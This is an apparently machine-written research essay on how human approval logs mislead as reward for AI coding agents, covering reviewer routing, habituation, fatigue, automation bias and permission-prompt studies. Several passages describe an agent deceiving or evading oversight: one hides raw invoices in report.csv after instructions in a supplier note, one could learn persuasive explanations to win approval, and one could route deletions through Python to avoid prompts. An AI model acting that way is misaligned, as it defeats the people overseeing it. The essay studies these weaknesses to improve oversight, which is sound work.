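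RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 diffs and merged more than 331,000. The diffs it reviewed were reversed a third as often as other diffs and caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Since RADAR selects low-risk diffs, this is weak evidence that it reviews better than people do, but it does suggest that the remaining diffs are riskier.

Removing easy work lowers a reviewer's approval rate even if the agent and the reviewer stay the same. Suppose 60% of an agent's changes are simple, and that 95% of the simple changes and 60% of the difficult ones are good. If S reviews everything, S approves 66.7%. Once an automatic lane takes the simple changes, S approves 52%. Meta made this kind of change when it relaxed a risk limit from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, so a log that spans that date mixes two populations of work.

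*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a similar division, with a fast lane for low-risk changes and sign-off by code owners for risky ones. It reports no measurements, but warns that the software may mistake a dangerous change for a low-risk one and send it down the fast lane. The log would then contain no human rejection of that change.

Suspicious outputs can also draw extra attention without a formal rule. In Yoshioka and colleagues' data, 5.8% of unmerged agentic pull requests had more than three reviewers, compared with 3.7% of merged ones. Each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.8% lower odds of a merge for agentic pull requests, but 2.7% higher odds for human ones. Reviewers may have joined because of problems in the pull request, or more reviewers may have found more to object to.

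Escalation can make a better model look worse. Suppose a company has L review the routine tasks and S review the hard ones. Model B does better work than model A on both, so the company gives B more of the hard tasks.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs, routine tasks | 80% | 85% |
| Good outputs, hard tasks | 50% | 60% |
| Approval by L, routine tasks | 88% | 89.75% |
| Approval by S, hard tasks | 45% | 52% |
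| Share of hard tasks | 20% | 70% |
| Logged approval overall | 79.4% | 63.3% |

B trails by 16.1 points. If L had judged everything, B would still trail by 2.3 points, because hard tasks fail more often. The other 13.8 points come from sending the hard tasks to S.

### Recorded and unrecorded reasons

The company can repair this comparison if its log says which tasks were hard. It calculates the approval rate separately for each kind of task and then gives both models the same mixture:

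Adjusted approval of model *m* = Σₓ v(x) · P(approve | m, x)

Here *x* is a combination of recorded features, such as "hard task, reviewer S", and v(x) is its weight, which is the same for both models. With equal weights for routine and hard tasks, A scores 66.5% and B 70.9%, so B correctly ranks higher. The company doesn't need to know how much of the low approval on hard tasks is due to S's strictness, because the reviewer and the kind of task are the same for both models.

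The adjustment requires that both models have outputs in every combination and that, within a combination, nothing else that affects approval differs between them. Bashi AI's log would fail the first requirement because no change from the lead's account relied on the lead's approval. The adjustment should also use only features that existed before the model wrote anything. If B's changes are shorter because B is better at the work, adjusting for length removes part of B's real advantage.

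The second requirement fails when people route outputs based on something that isn't in the log. Suppose a team lead glances at each output and forwards the ones that look wrong to an expert. Of 1,000 outputs, 700 are good and 300 are bad, and the lead forwards 10% of the good ones and half of the bad. The expert receives 70 good and 150 bad outputs, and a generalist receives the other 780. Even if both apply exactly S's standards, the expert approves 32% of the outputs they receive and the generalist approves 67%.

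From the log, the expert looks far stricter. A developer who corrects for that apparent strictness will give extra credit to whatever the expert approves, and so will reward outputs for having looked suspicious. A larger log doesn't help, because the lead's impression is missing from every row. Random assignment of some outputs removes the link. Otherwise the developer has to record the reasons for routing as they arise, which takes at least these fields:

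- **The people and programs involved:** who ran the agent, who opened the output, who decided to approve it, and which account or script submitted the approval.
- **The route:** code-owner rule, recommendation, author's choice, reviewer's own choice or escalation, with the version of the rule in force.
- **The alternatives:** everyone who was eligible or received an invitation, who declined or did not answer, and how many reviews each had waiting.
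- **The task before the model began:** the repository, the kind of work, an estimate of its difficulty, and the reason for giving it to this model.
- **The output at the moment of routing:** model version, files touched, size, description, test results, and any risk score with its limit.
- **Histories that affect the route or the verdict:** the source's earlier incidents and rejections, and the submitter's record, which *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) lists among the known correlates of merging.
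- **Every transfer:** who forwarded the output, to whom, when and why, written down before the new reviewer decides.
- **Outputs without a human verdict:** whether software approved them, the author withdrew them, or they are still waiting.

The reason for a transfer is the hardest field to fill in well. A developer can check and adjust for a specific reason, such as "touches payment code". A vague one, such as "looks odd", still shows that somebody selected the output by eye, so the developer can exclude it from any estimate of the expert's strictness.

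## Habituation and fatigue: how one reviewer's approvals change over time

Reviewers L and S in the earlier examples never change, so L approves 60% of bad outputs in January and in July. Real reviewers may be less steady. A reviewer may skim a pull request after approving two hundred similar ones, when the queue is long, or at the end of a shift. Leniency, λⱼ, and attention, aⱼ, would then depend on the date, the hour and what the person has reviewed before. Habituation is a decline in scrutiny caused by repeated exposure to similar requests. Fatigue comes from accumulated effort and should pass with rest.

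### Comparing an earlier model with a later one

Suppose one person reviews everything an agent produces. In spring this reviewer approves 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones. By autumn, several hundred reviews later, the figures are 95% and 50%. The company switches the agent to a new model in summer, but 70% of its outputs are good both before and after the switch.

The approval rate in spring is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69%. In autumn it is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 50% = 81.5%. The new model looks 12.5 points better, although the quality of the work hasn't changed. Even a much worse model would get an autumn approval rate above 69%, as long as more than about 42% of its outputs were good.

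With 1 for the earlier period and 2 for the later one, the change in logged approval is

P₂ − P₁ = (g₂ − g₁)(T₂ − F₂) + g₁(T₂ − T₁) + (1 − g₁)(F₂ − F₁)

Only the first term depends on a change in quality. In the example it is zero, and the other two terms contribute 3.5 and 9 points. As with uneven routing, collecting more reviews doesn't help. Running both models during the same weeks, with the same reviewer, would remove most of the problem.

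Training on a short batch of fresh approvals, as in Cursor's cycle of a few hours, is fairly safe from slow drift because the reviewer judges all the outputs in about the same state. The risk is greater when a developer pools a year of approvals from successive versions of a model. Whatever style the latest version uses then earns a higher average reward, partly because reviewers had relaxed by the time they saw it. If people relax only towards outputs that look familiar, even a single day's approvals will favour the familiar style.

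### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this kind of drift in public code reviews. They used AIDev, a collection of pull requests that AI coding agents submitted to GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. They selected the 400 people who had each reviewed ten or more of these pull requests between January and July 2025. These reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews in total, with a median of 17 each.

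Approvals made up 30.1% of the reviews in the first half of each person's record and 36.8% in the second half. In more than half of the reviews, the reviewer only left comments, without approving or requesting changes, so the low figures don't mean that reviewers turned down most of the code.

The study also divided each person's reviews, from first to latest, into ten equal groups (deciles). Approval rose from 27.9% in the first decile to 42.4% in the last, with a few small dips, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The 14.5-point rise in approval is larger than the difference between the halves because it compares the two ends of the same trend, whereas the figure for each half is an average.

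Of the 400 reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% less approving and 20% did not change. The shifts had a standard deviation of 25 points, about four times the average shift. Chance could account for most of this spread, because a typical reviewer has only eight or nine reviews in each half. The data therefore support an average drift but can't show which reviewers drifted. The sample also leaves out anyone who stopped using agents before their tenth review, and those people may well have been becoming less approving.

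Reviewers wrote less as they gained experience. Inline comments, which attach to a particular line of code, fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first decile to 0.79 in the last, and words per review fell from 18.6 to 13.5. The median time from the opening of a pull request to the review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the early half to 13.5 hours in the late half. That includes time spent waiting in a queue, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

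### What the controls rule out

Coding agents received updates during 2025, so approvals might have risen for everybody at about the same time. To check this, Yu, Jia and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each of 343 reviewers, predicting approval from both the reviewer's experience and the calendar date. They left out the other 57, who had approved everything or nothing. Experience had a positive coefficient for 65% of the 343 reviewers, and the date did for 46%.

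This is only weak evidence against a single improvement that reached everyone at once, because experience and date rise together for any one person, and a regression on one or two dozen reviews can barely separate them. An agent's work can also improve as the person using it gains experience, because people learn which tasks it handles well and how to word the instructions. The person who reviews an agent's code is often the one who gave it the task, so their later approvals may go to better work.

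The size of the changes does not explain the rise, since the median number of changed lines stayed nearly flat over the seven months. The later changes could still have been easier, because a forty-line change may rename a variable or rewrite a login check.

The study's most useful control is its set of 11,415 reviews of human pull requests from the same repositories. Of the reviewers, 728 had reviewed both human and agent pull requests. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of agent pull requests and 37.8% of human ones. By June, the human approval rate had fallen to 29.1%, and the agent rate was about 10 points higher. The gap widened in July, when reviewers approved 41.7% of agent pull requests and 22.2% of human ones, but the human figure comes from only 207 reviews.

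Reviewers were therefore not simply becoming more generous to everyone. But the approval rate for agent code could have risen because reviewers were growing careless about it or because the agents were getting better. The comparison also uses monthly averages, because only 26 reviewers had enough data to compare their own earlier and later decisions. Approvals of human code may have fallen because teams started giving their simple tasks to agents and keeping the hard ones, which would also raise the agents' approval rate without any change in the reviewers.

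A further check used 108 people who had reviewed more than one agent. If one agent's improvement had caused the rise, approval should have risen only for that agent. Among reviewers with at least five reviews of an agent, approval rose by 9.8 points for Copilot, 9.4 for Codex and 8.7 for Devin, and fell by 10.3 for Cursor, which had only ten reviewers in this comparison. The similar rises for the first three agents suggest that the reviewers changed, but the same pattern would appear if all three agents had improved, and all of them had received updates. Yu, Jia and colleagues call this control underpowered because only one or two reviewer–agent pairs allow a direct comparison.

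Across all 400 reviewers, the change in approval differed more between agents. Approval rose by 9.1 points for Copilot (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 12.3), 3.8 for Devin (−0.8 to 8.3) and 1.8 for Codex (−6.4 to 9.6), and fell by 1.4 for Cursor (−14.8 to 10.3). Only Copilot's interval excludes zero, so the finding applies mainly to people who review Copilot.

### Habituation, justified trust or workload

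The rise has three plausible explanations. Reviewers may have become habituated, they may have learned correctly that the agents deserve more trust, or growing backlogs may have led them to clear items the quickest way they could.

| Observation | Habituation | Justified trust | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| More approvals of agent code | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Fewer comments | Expected | Expected | Expected |
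| Longer wait before review | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Expected |
| No such rise for human code | Expected | Expected | Not expected |
| Rise follows experience more than date | Expected | Expected if people learn to use the agent better | Expected only if backlogs grow with experience |

*Habituation at the Gate* favours habituation under a growing workload as the explanation. It argues mainly that a reviewer with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as closely, whereas comments tended to fall more among reviewers whose approvals rose more (a rank correlation of −0.56). Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those who stayed within 5 points wrote about as many as before.

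A rise in approvals and a fall in comments is weaker evidence of habituation or fatigue than it seems. Reviewers have to explain what is wrong when they request changes but not when they approve, so someone who approves more will usually comment less, even after reading every line. Better code also gives a careful reviewer less to comment on. And if an agent has earned some trust, checking its work less closely is a reasonable use of time.

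Workload could explain the longer waits, but it doesn't explain why human code would get fewer approvals under the same backlog. The study also found no clear link between longer waits and approval. The correlation was 0.08, which could be due to chance.

The quality of the approved code could show whether approvals rose because the reviewer relaxed or because the agent improved. In the invented example, 8.7% of the changes that the reviewer approved in spring were bad. If the approval rate then rises from 69% to 81.5% because the reviewer has relaxed, the share of bad changes among those approved rises to 18.4%. If the reviewer hasn't changed and the agent has improved enough to produce the same rise, the share falls to 3%. Even a rough count of later bugs could distinguish the two cases, but AIDev has no such measure, and Yu, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that rising approval would be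 rational if the agents had improved. A statistical model that lets each reviewer's severity change over time also needs outputs of known quality.

Justified trust in an agent would be good for the team, but it would still distort the reward, because a reviewer who relies on the agent's reputation partly bases approval of new output on past work. In the example, the reviewer's approval multiplies the odds that an output is good by 4.5 in spring but by only 1.9 in autumn. If the agent had also improved over that time, from 70% good outputs to 85%, the logged approval rate would have risen from 69% to about 88%, making a 15-point improvement look like 19 points.

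The study recommends rotating reviewers, checking long runs of approvals and showing people how their own approval rates have changed, but it tested none of these measures. A long run of approvals is weak evidence of habitual approval, because a careful reviewer of a good agent will also produce one.

### The language of the comments

If reviewers were losing interest, their comments might become vaguer or more repetitive before their approvals changed. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) looked for such changes in 10,104 inline comments. It uses the same 400 reviewers and 11,429 reviews as the first paper, and Haoran Yu and Lifei Liu worked on both. It again finds that approvals rose, from 30.5% to 36.6% when each reviewer counts equally. This confirms the calculation but is not an independent replication, so anything unusual about these reviewers or these seven months would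 affect both papers.

In the follow-up, a straight line with a slope of about 1.6 points per decile fitted the approval rate better than a series of steps. Reviewers didn't suddenly begin approving code with little scrutiny, so a developer can't repair the log by discarding everything after a certain date.

The study measured four properties of the comments:

- **Lexical diversity:** how varied the vocabulary is.
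- **Shannon entropy:** how unpredictable the choice of words is within a comment.
- **Technical specificity:** how often the comment mentions things like file names, line numbers and code.
- **Constructive specificity:** whether the comment asks a question, proposes an action or includes code.

None of the measures of comment quality declined steadily with experience. This was also true among comments of at least 15 words and among those of medium length. Average comment length barely changed, from 17.6 words in the first decile to 17.5 in the last. Experienced reviewers wrote fewer comments, but not noticeably emptier ones. This is consistent with reviewers skipping some inspections and doing others properly, or with their finding fewer faults. Half of the comments had 11 words or fewer, so these measures could also have missed a small decline in quality.

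*Beyond Lexical Metrics* did find a change with a different method, using a language model to turn each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for comments with similar meanings. The average distance between a reviewer's early and late comments was 0.444, compared with 0.330 between two random halves of their comments. The direction of the change varied between reviewers. Comments written close together often concern the same feature or bug, so the difference may reflect what people were reviewing rather than how carefully they reviewed it.

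The study then trained a classifier to tell whether five consecutive comments came from the late half of a reviewer's comments. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.74, compared with 0.71 for always answering "late". Even a better score would have shown only that comments change over time, because no one had labelled any reviewer as habituated.

Comment language doesn't seem to work as an early warning either. Changes in the approval rate helped predict later changes in the technical specificity of comments, but specificity only weakly predicted later approval rates, and that relationship disappeared after a correction for the number of tests. For the same human-written pull requests, *Habituation at the Gate* reports a falling approval rate, while the follow-up reports no clear direction. Either result is evidence against a general rise in leniency, but the widening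 gap between approval rates for agent and human code is less certain than the first paper suggests.

### Fatigue within a working day

A reviewer's approvals can also change within hours. People who check an agent's commands catch fewer bad ones as a session goes on, as the next section describes. One possible cause is decision fatigue, the idea that making many decisions in a row tires people and pushes them towards the easiest choice.

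The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) studied 1,112 rulings by eight judges over 50 days. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. Refusing also took less work, with unfavourable rulings averaging 5.2 minutes and favourable ones 7.4.

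On this account, tired judges refuse more often because refusal keeps things as they are. A tired code reviewer might instead approve more often, since requesting changes requires a reason and leads to another round of review. Fatigue could therefore make one approval log too strict and another too lenient, depending on which answer is easier to give.

The parole result has many critics. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, pointed out that it holds only if the order of cases is unrelated to the breaks. After collecting another 227 decisions and interviewing hearing participants, they objected that prisoners with a lawyer were more likely to appear soon after a break. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used simulations to argue that the original study overestimated the size of the effect. Collins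 explains in *The “effect is too large” heuristic* that a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will end each session with short ones. Because favourable rulings take longer, those short cases are mostly refusals, and Glöckner's simulation produced a drop about as large as the real one without assuming that judges tire. Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges* goes further and dismisses the finding because no psychological mechanism could plausibly have so large an effect.

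Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, studied the same parole setting again with new data. In 804 rulings, the chance of parole fell from about 60% early in a session to around 30% late in it, a much smaller drop than in the original study. The drop remained when they analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately, and they found little sign that judges were planning around the length of the session. The evidence for the pattern now looks stronger than its harshest critics allowed. But two of the original researchers worked on the new study, which covers the same courts and doesn't show whether the cause is fatigue, hunger or mood.

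The evidence from healthcare is also mixed. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites earlier findings that doctors prescribe more antibiotics later in a shift and more opioids for back pain late in the day. But different kinds of patients may come at different hours, which could also explain these patterns.

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They analyzed 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where 174 nurses rated how urgently each caller needed to see someone. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before they got the data. In the early afternoon, the morning and afternoon shifts overlap, and calls go to whichever nurse is free. Nurses on the morning shift had worked 6.5 hours and handled about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had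 worked just over half an hour and handled about four. Any difference between their ratings should therefore come from the nurses and not the callers.

Tired nurses were expected to fall back on their own most common rating for that kind of call, and to rate calls as more urgent to be safe. Neither happened to any meaningful degree. The odds of choosing the usual rating were 1.07 times as high for the morning shift (95% interval 0.94 to 1.20), and the difference in urgency was a twentieth of a standard deviation. Calls just before and just after a break differed slightly in the opposite direction.

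Andersson and colleagues report that their data were at least 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the effect they predicted. That figure depends partly on their statistical model, which allowed in advance for enormous effects and so makes a small effect look more like none. The intervals are a better guide. If a code reviewer's odds of approving rose by a factor of 1.20, the top of the interval for the usual rating, an approval rate of 70% would rise to about 74%.

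The same data show that a pattern in a log can easily be mistaken for fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and to 21.1% at around midnight. Andersson and colleagues attribute this mainly to changes in who calls and why, and to factors such as clinic opening hours. If a reviewer's approval rate rises in the evening, the cause may likewise be the kind of work that people leave until then.

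A study of one advice line can't rule out fatigue effects everywhere. The nurses used decision-support software that may have kept their ratings steady, and no one asked them how tired they felt. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including one on 605,835 earnings forecasts that found analysts were less accurate on days when they issued many. Still, the Swedish study separates the effect of fatigue from differences between cases better than a simple comparison by time of day does, and it gives little reason to expect that an ordinary shift changes approvals much.

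### Strain in preference data

General leniency cancels out when a rater compares two answers, but the rater's condition can still distort the comparison by changing which kind of answer appeals to them. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that people who rate AI outputs under prolonged stress, for example after reading many messages about abuse or self-harm, might come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but measures no change in any rater. Most of the evidence it cites about working conditions concerns content moderators, not people who compare answers.

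Its calculation shows why a modest shift could matter. Let p₀ be the normal probability of preferring answer A to answer B, *f* the share of judgments that people make under strain, and δ the amount by which strain changes the probability. The probability in the pooled data is then

p = p₀ + fδ

If 20% of judgments come from strained raters and strain adds 15 percentage points to their preference for A, an overall preference of 50% becomes 53%. A reward model that fits this exactly gives A 0.12 more reward than B. Further training can enlarge this advantage. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and with a penalty of strength β, the odds of producing A instead of B grow by a factor of exp(0.12/β), or about 3.3 when β = 0.1. All these inputs, including β, are invented for illustration, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say theirs are.

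Hiring more raters doesn't remove the shift if they all work under the same conditions. It also adds less precision than hiring the same number of independent raters would. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

The proposed pilot would compare three training stages of one open model on 200 prompts to find out whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable. It would not test the hypothesis itself, which would require records of individual raters over time. With such records, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would look for preferences that drift within a session or after a run of distressing prompts. They would treat the hypothesis as weaker if the drift vanished once they accounted for the topic, the model version and changes in the instructions to raters. Researchers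 could run part of this test on approvals too, because AIDev records who wrote each review and when. They could check whether the same 400 people approve more towards the end of a long run of reviews on a single day.

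## Automation bias and the approval of agent actions

A reviewer can approve a bad output simply because they trust the system that produced it, even if they aren't tired and haven't seen many like it. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output or advice instead of checking it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises literature that distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. A user makes an error of commission if they let an agent delete a folder because the agent wrongly called it unused. They make an error of omission if they merge the agent's code without noticing that a security check is missing, because the agent didn't mention it.

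Automation bias can affect a person's first decision because, unlike habituation, it requires no earlier requests, only trust in the source. The boundary between the two isn't sharp, because a run of good outputs both repeats the task and gives the person a reason to trust the source. Attention also plays a part in both. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which attributes automation bias to how people divide limited attention and reports that they skip checks more often under a heavy mental load.

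*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that deliberately built up trust in AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

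### Wrong advice from a language model

A randomized trial from 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, offered diagnostic suggestions from ChatGPT-4o to 44 physicians in Pakistan. The physicians had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore the suggestions. Half got error-free suggestions, while the other half got suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

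Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free suggestions and 73.3% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with error-free suggestions and 76.1% with the flawed set, which had errors in three of the six cases. If the errors did not affect the other three cases, the gap in correct first diagnoses would be about 29 points in the cases with errors.

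The trial had no group without advice, so some of the gap may come from physicians who lost the help of a correct suggestion rather than from physicians misled by a wrong one. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) could separate these effects in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* because their 46 physicians answered each dermatology question alone before seeing the model's answer and its sources. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 and gave it up in 17.

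When physicians judged that at least one citation supported the wrong answer, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 decisions, compared with 23 of 25 when no citation seemed to support it. Chanda and colleagues conclude that the physicians were not deferring blindly. But the researchers did not assign convincing citations at random, and physicians already inclined to switch may have judged the citations more favorably.

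Low rates of automation bias in other studies can be misleading. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists using an AI system that was not a language model, reports that wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. But the 560 include all the assessments in which the advice was right or the expert was already wrong. By the same measure, the physicians in the dermatology study would also look resistant, since they abandoned a correct answer in only 23 of 736 decisions, or about 3%. The false-approval rate needs a narrower denominator that includes only the cases where there was an error to catch.

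People can rely on a model more selectively if they know which outputs are doubtful. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians judged six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, which were wrong in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, computed from ratings by three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9).

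A physician making a diagnosis normally forms an opinion of the case, but someone who has asked an agent to repair a program may have no idea which command should come next, and so is less equipped to reject a bad one. They may also see the agent's explanation of why the command is needed. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a classifier model allows or blocks commands in place of the user, and the company hides the agent's explanations from it so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. An agent that earns reward from human approvals could learn to write explanations that persuade people.

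### What a permission prompt shows

A permission prompt often contains little to check. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, and that a few products only ask "Allow this action?". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", a common command for installing software. It looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. The same paper attributes 105 of 290 incident reports partly to user review. The user had switched on automatic approval in 80 of them and the prompt was uninformative in 31; some reports involved both.

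Even a complete description of the command may not be enough for a user to spot a problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't see the problem without knowing what the agent did several steps earlier.

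Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The simplest prompt gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the command, and the third also included the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but stated their combined consequence in a sentence or two, for example that an attachment was built from raw invoices.

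As before, an approval multiplies the odds that a request is safe by T/F. A rejection multiplies the odds that the request is unsafe by (1 − F)/(1 − T). The last two columns show these factors, calculated from the results.

| Prompt | Safe requests approved | Unsafe requests approved | Median time | Value of an approval | Value of a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 91.7% | 55.0% | 16.3 s | 1.7 | 5.4 |
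| Exact command | 90.0% | 43.3% | 23.4 s | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| Full log | 87.5% | 32.5% | 38.6 s | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| Stated consequence | 85.8% | 24.2% | 33.2 s | 3.6 | 5.4 |

More context made approvals more informative but hardly changed how informative rejections were. The difference in unsafe approvals between the full log and the stated consequence could be due to chance, since the interval runs from 19.7 points fewer with the stated consequence to 3.8 more. The volunteers were unpaid, and Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. Unsafe requests were also far more common than in ordinary use, which may have made people more suspicious.

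Outside an experiment, people may spend less than 16 seconds on each decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant for a day's errands and decided whether to allow each of its 18 actions. They took an average of 142 seconds for all 18, or about eight seconds per action. They allowed 94.1% of the actions their task required and 40.3% of those that went beyond it.

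### Rules that remove later decisions

In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people who use AI agents said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they choose "Always Allow" simply to get rid of them. That choice creates a rule for future commands, although the user may only have wanted to get on with their work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, likewise warns designers against reading repeated approvals as a stable preference.

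Such rules are common in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking. About 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow general-purpose programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. 62% of users have at least once clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or switched off permission checks, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

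Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests. The user allows all 900 requests to run tests and 70 of the other 100, so the approval rate is 97%. The user then adds a rule that allows all tests. If the developer counts only answers to prompts, the rate falls to 70%, although neither the agent nor the user has changed. If the developer also counts the tests that the rule allows as approvals, the rate stays at 97%, but 900 of the 970 approvals no longer involve a decision.

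Rules also change who is still asked for approval. Yan asked another 35 participants to set rules in advance for four categories of action. For access to private information, 23 chose to be asked each time, 10 chose "never" and 2 chose "allow". The assistant later tried to read the user's bank transactions, which nobody had requested. Of the 23 people who saw a prompt, 15 (65%) approved. Across all 35, the action went ahead for only 17 (49%), because the most reluctant people had already refused by rule and would be missing from a log of answered prompts.

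Broad approval rules could teach an agent to avoid review. If a user allows every Python command, a deletion written as a Python script runs without a prompt, but the user might refuse the same deletion written as a shell command. A reward that counts automatically allowed commands as approvals would then favour the script.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic measured false approvals directly and published the results in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran.

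Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, and the rest approved it. Testers who saw it early in a session refused about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the position of the command at random, or how many testers were in each group. If people who click quickly also get through more prompts, they would be overrepresented in the later group, and the fall would appear even if nobody's attention had changed.

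The early figure matters more here because about 83% of testers approved a dangerous command before a long session could have worn them down. This is consistent with automation bias but doesn't prove it. Professional testers may have formed a habit of approving by clicking through thousands of similar prompts in earlier jobs. Others may have approved without trusting the agent because they thought nothing in a test environment could do real damage.

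Anthropic published the study to justify a change to its product. From 14 August, new sessions on several plans would run in "auto mode", in which the classifier reviews commands instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic chose the commands and doesn't list them, so readers can't check its claim that they were clearly dangerous. The classifier's result gives the claim some support, because it suggests that most of the commands could be recognised as dangerous from their text and the user's instructions. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation leads to unsafe clicking, but asks for independent evidence for Anthropic's claim that auto mode stops attacks through hidden instructions.

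The larger weakness is that the testers were not working on their own projects. People probably take more care when they could lose their own files. But even if the testers had caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still have approved 59% of them. The experiment therefore shows that false approvals can be very common among people competent to review code, even when the danger is visible in the prompt. It doesn't measure the false-approval rate for ordinary users.

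Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so the comparison is weak evidence about which mode is safer. It also doesn't show how many dangerous requests users refused.

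### Usage figures for prompts and plans

In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier figure, from March 2026, was 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful user would approve too. If ordinary users missed dangerous commands as often as the testers did, a 97% approval rate would be consistent with any share of dangerous requests from zero to about 22%.

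Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Plans deserve rejection more often, because a safe plan may still take the wrong approach, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes. The gap therefore doesn't measure a difference in attention. It does show that users are willing to say no to the agent, so a general reluctance to refuse can't explain why they reject so few commands.

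### What the labels are worth as reward

The tester study gives F but not T, because Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused ordinary commands. If nearly all prompts in normal use are safe, the 97% approval rate is a rough substitute for T. An approval then multiplies the odds that a command is safe by 0.97/0.864, or about 1.12, while a rejection multiplies the odds that it is dangerous by 0.136/0.03, or about 4.5.

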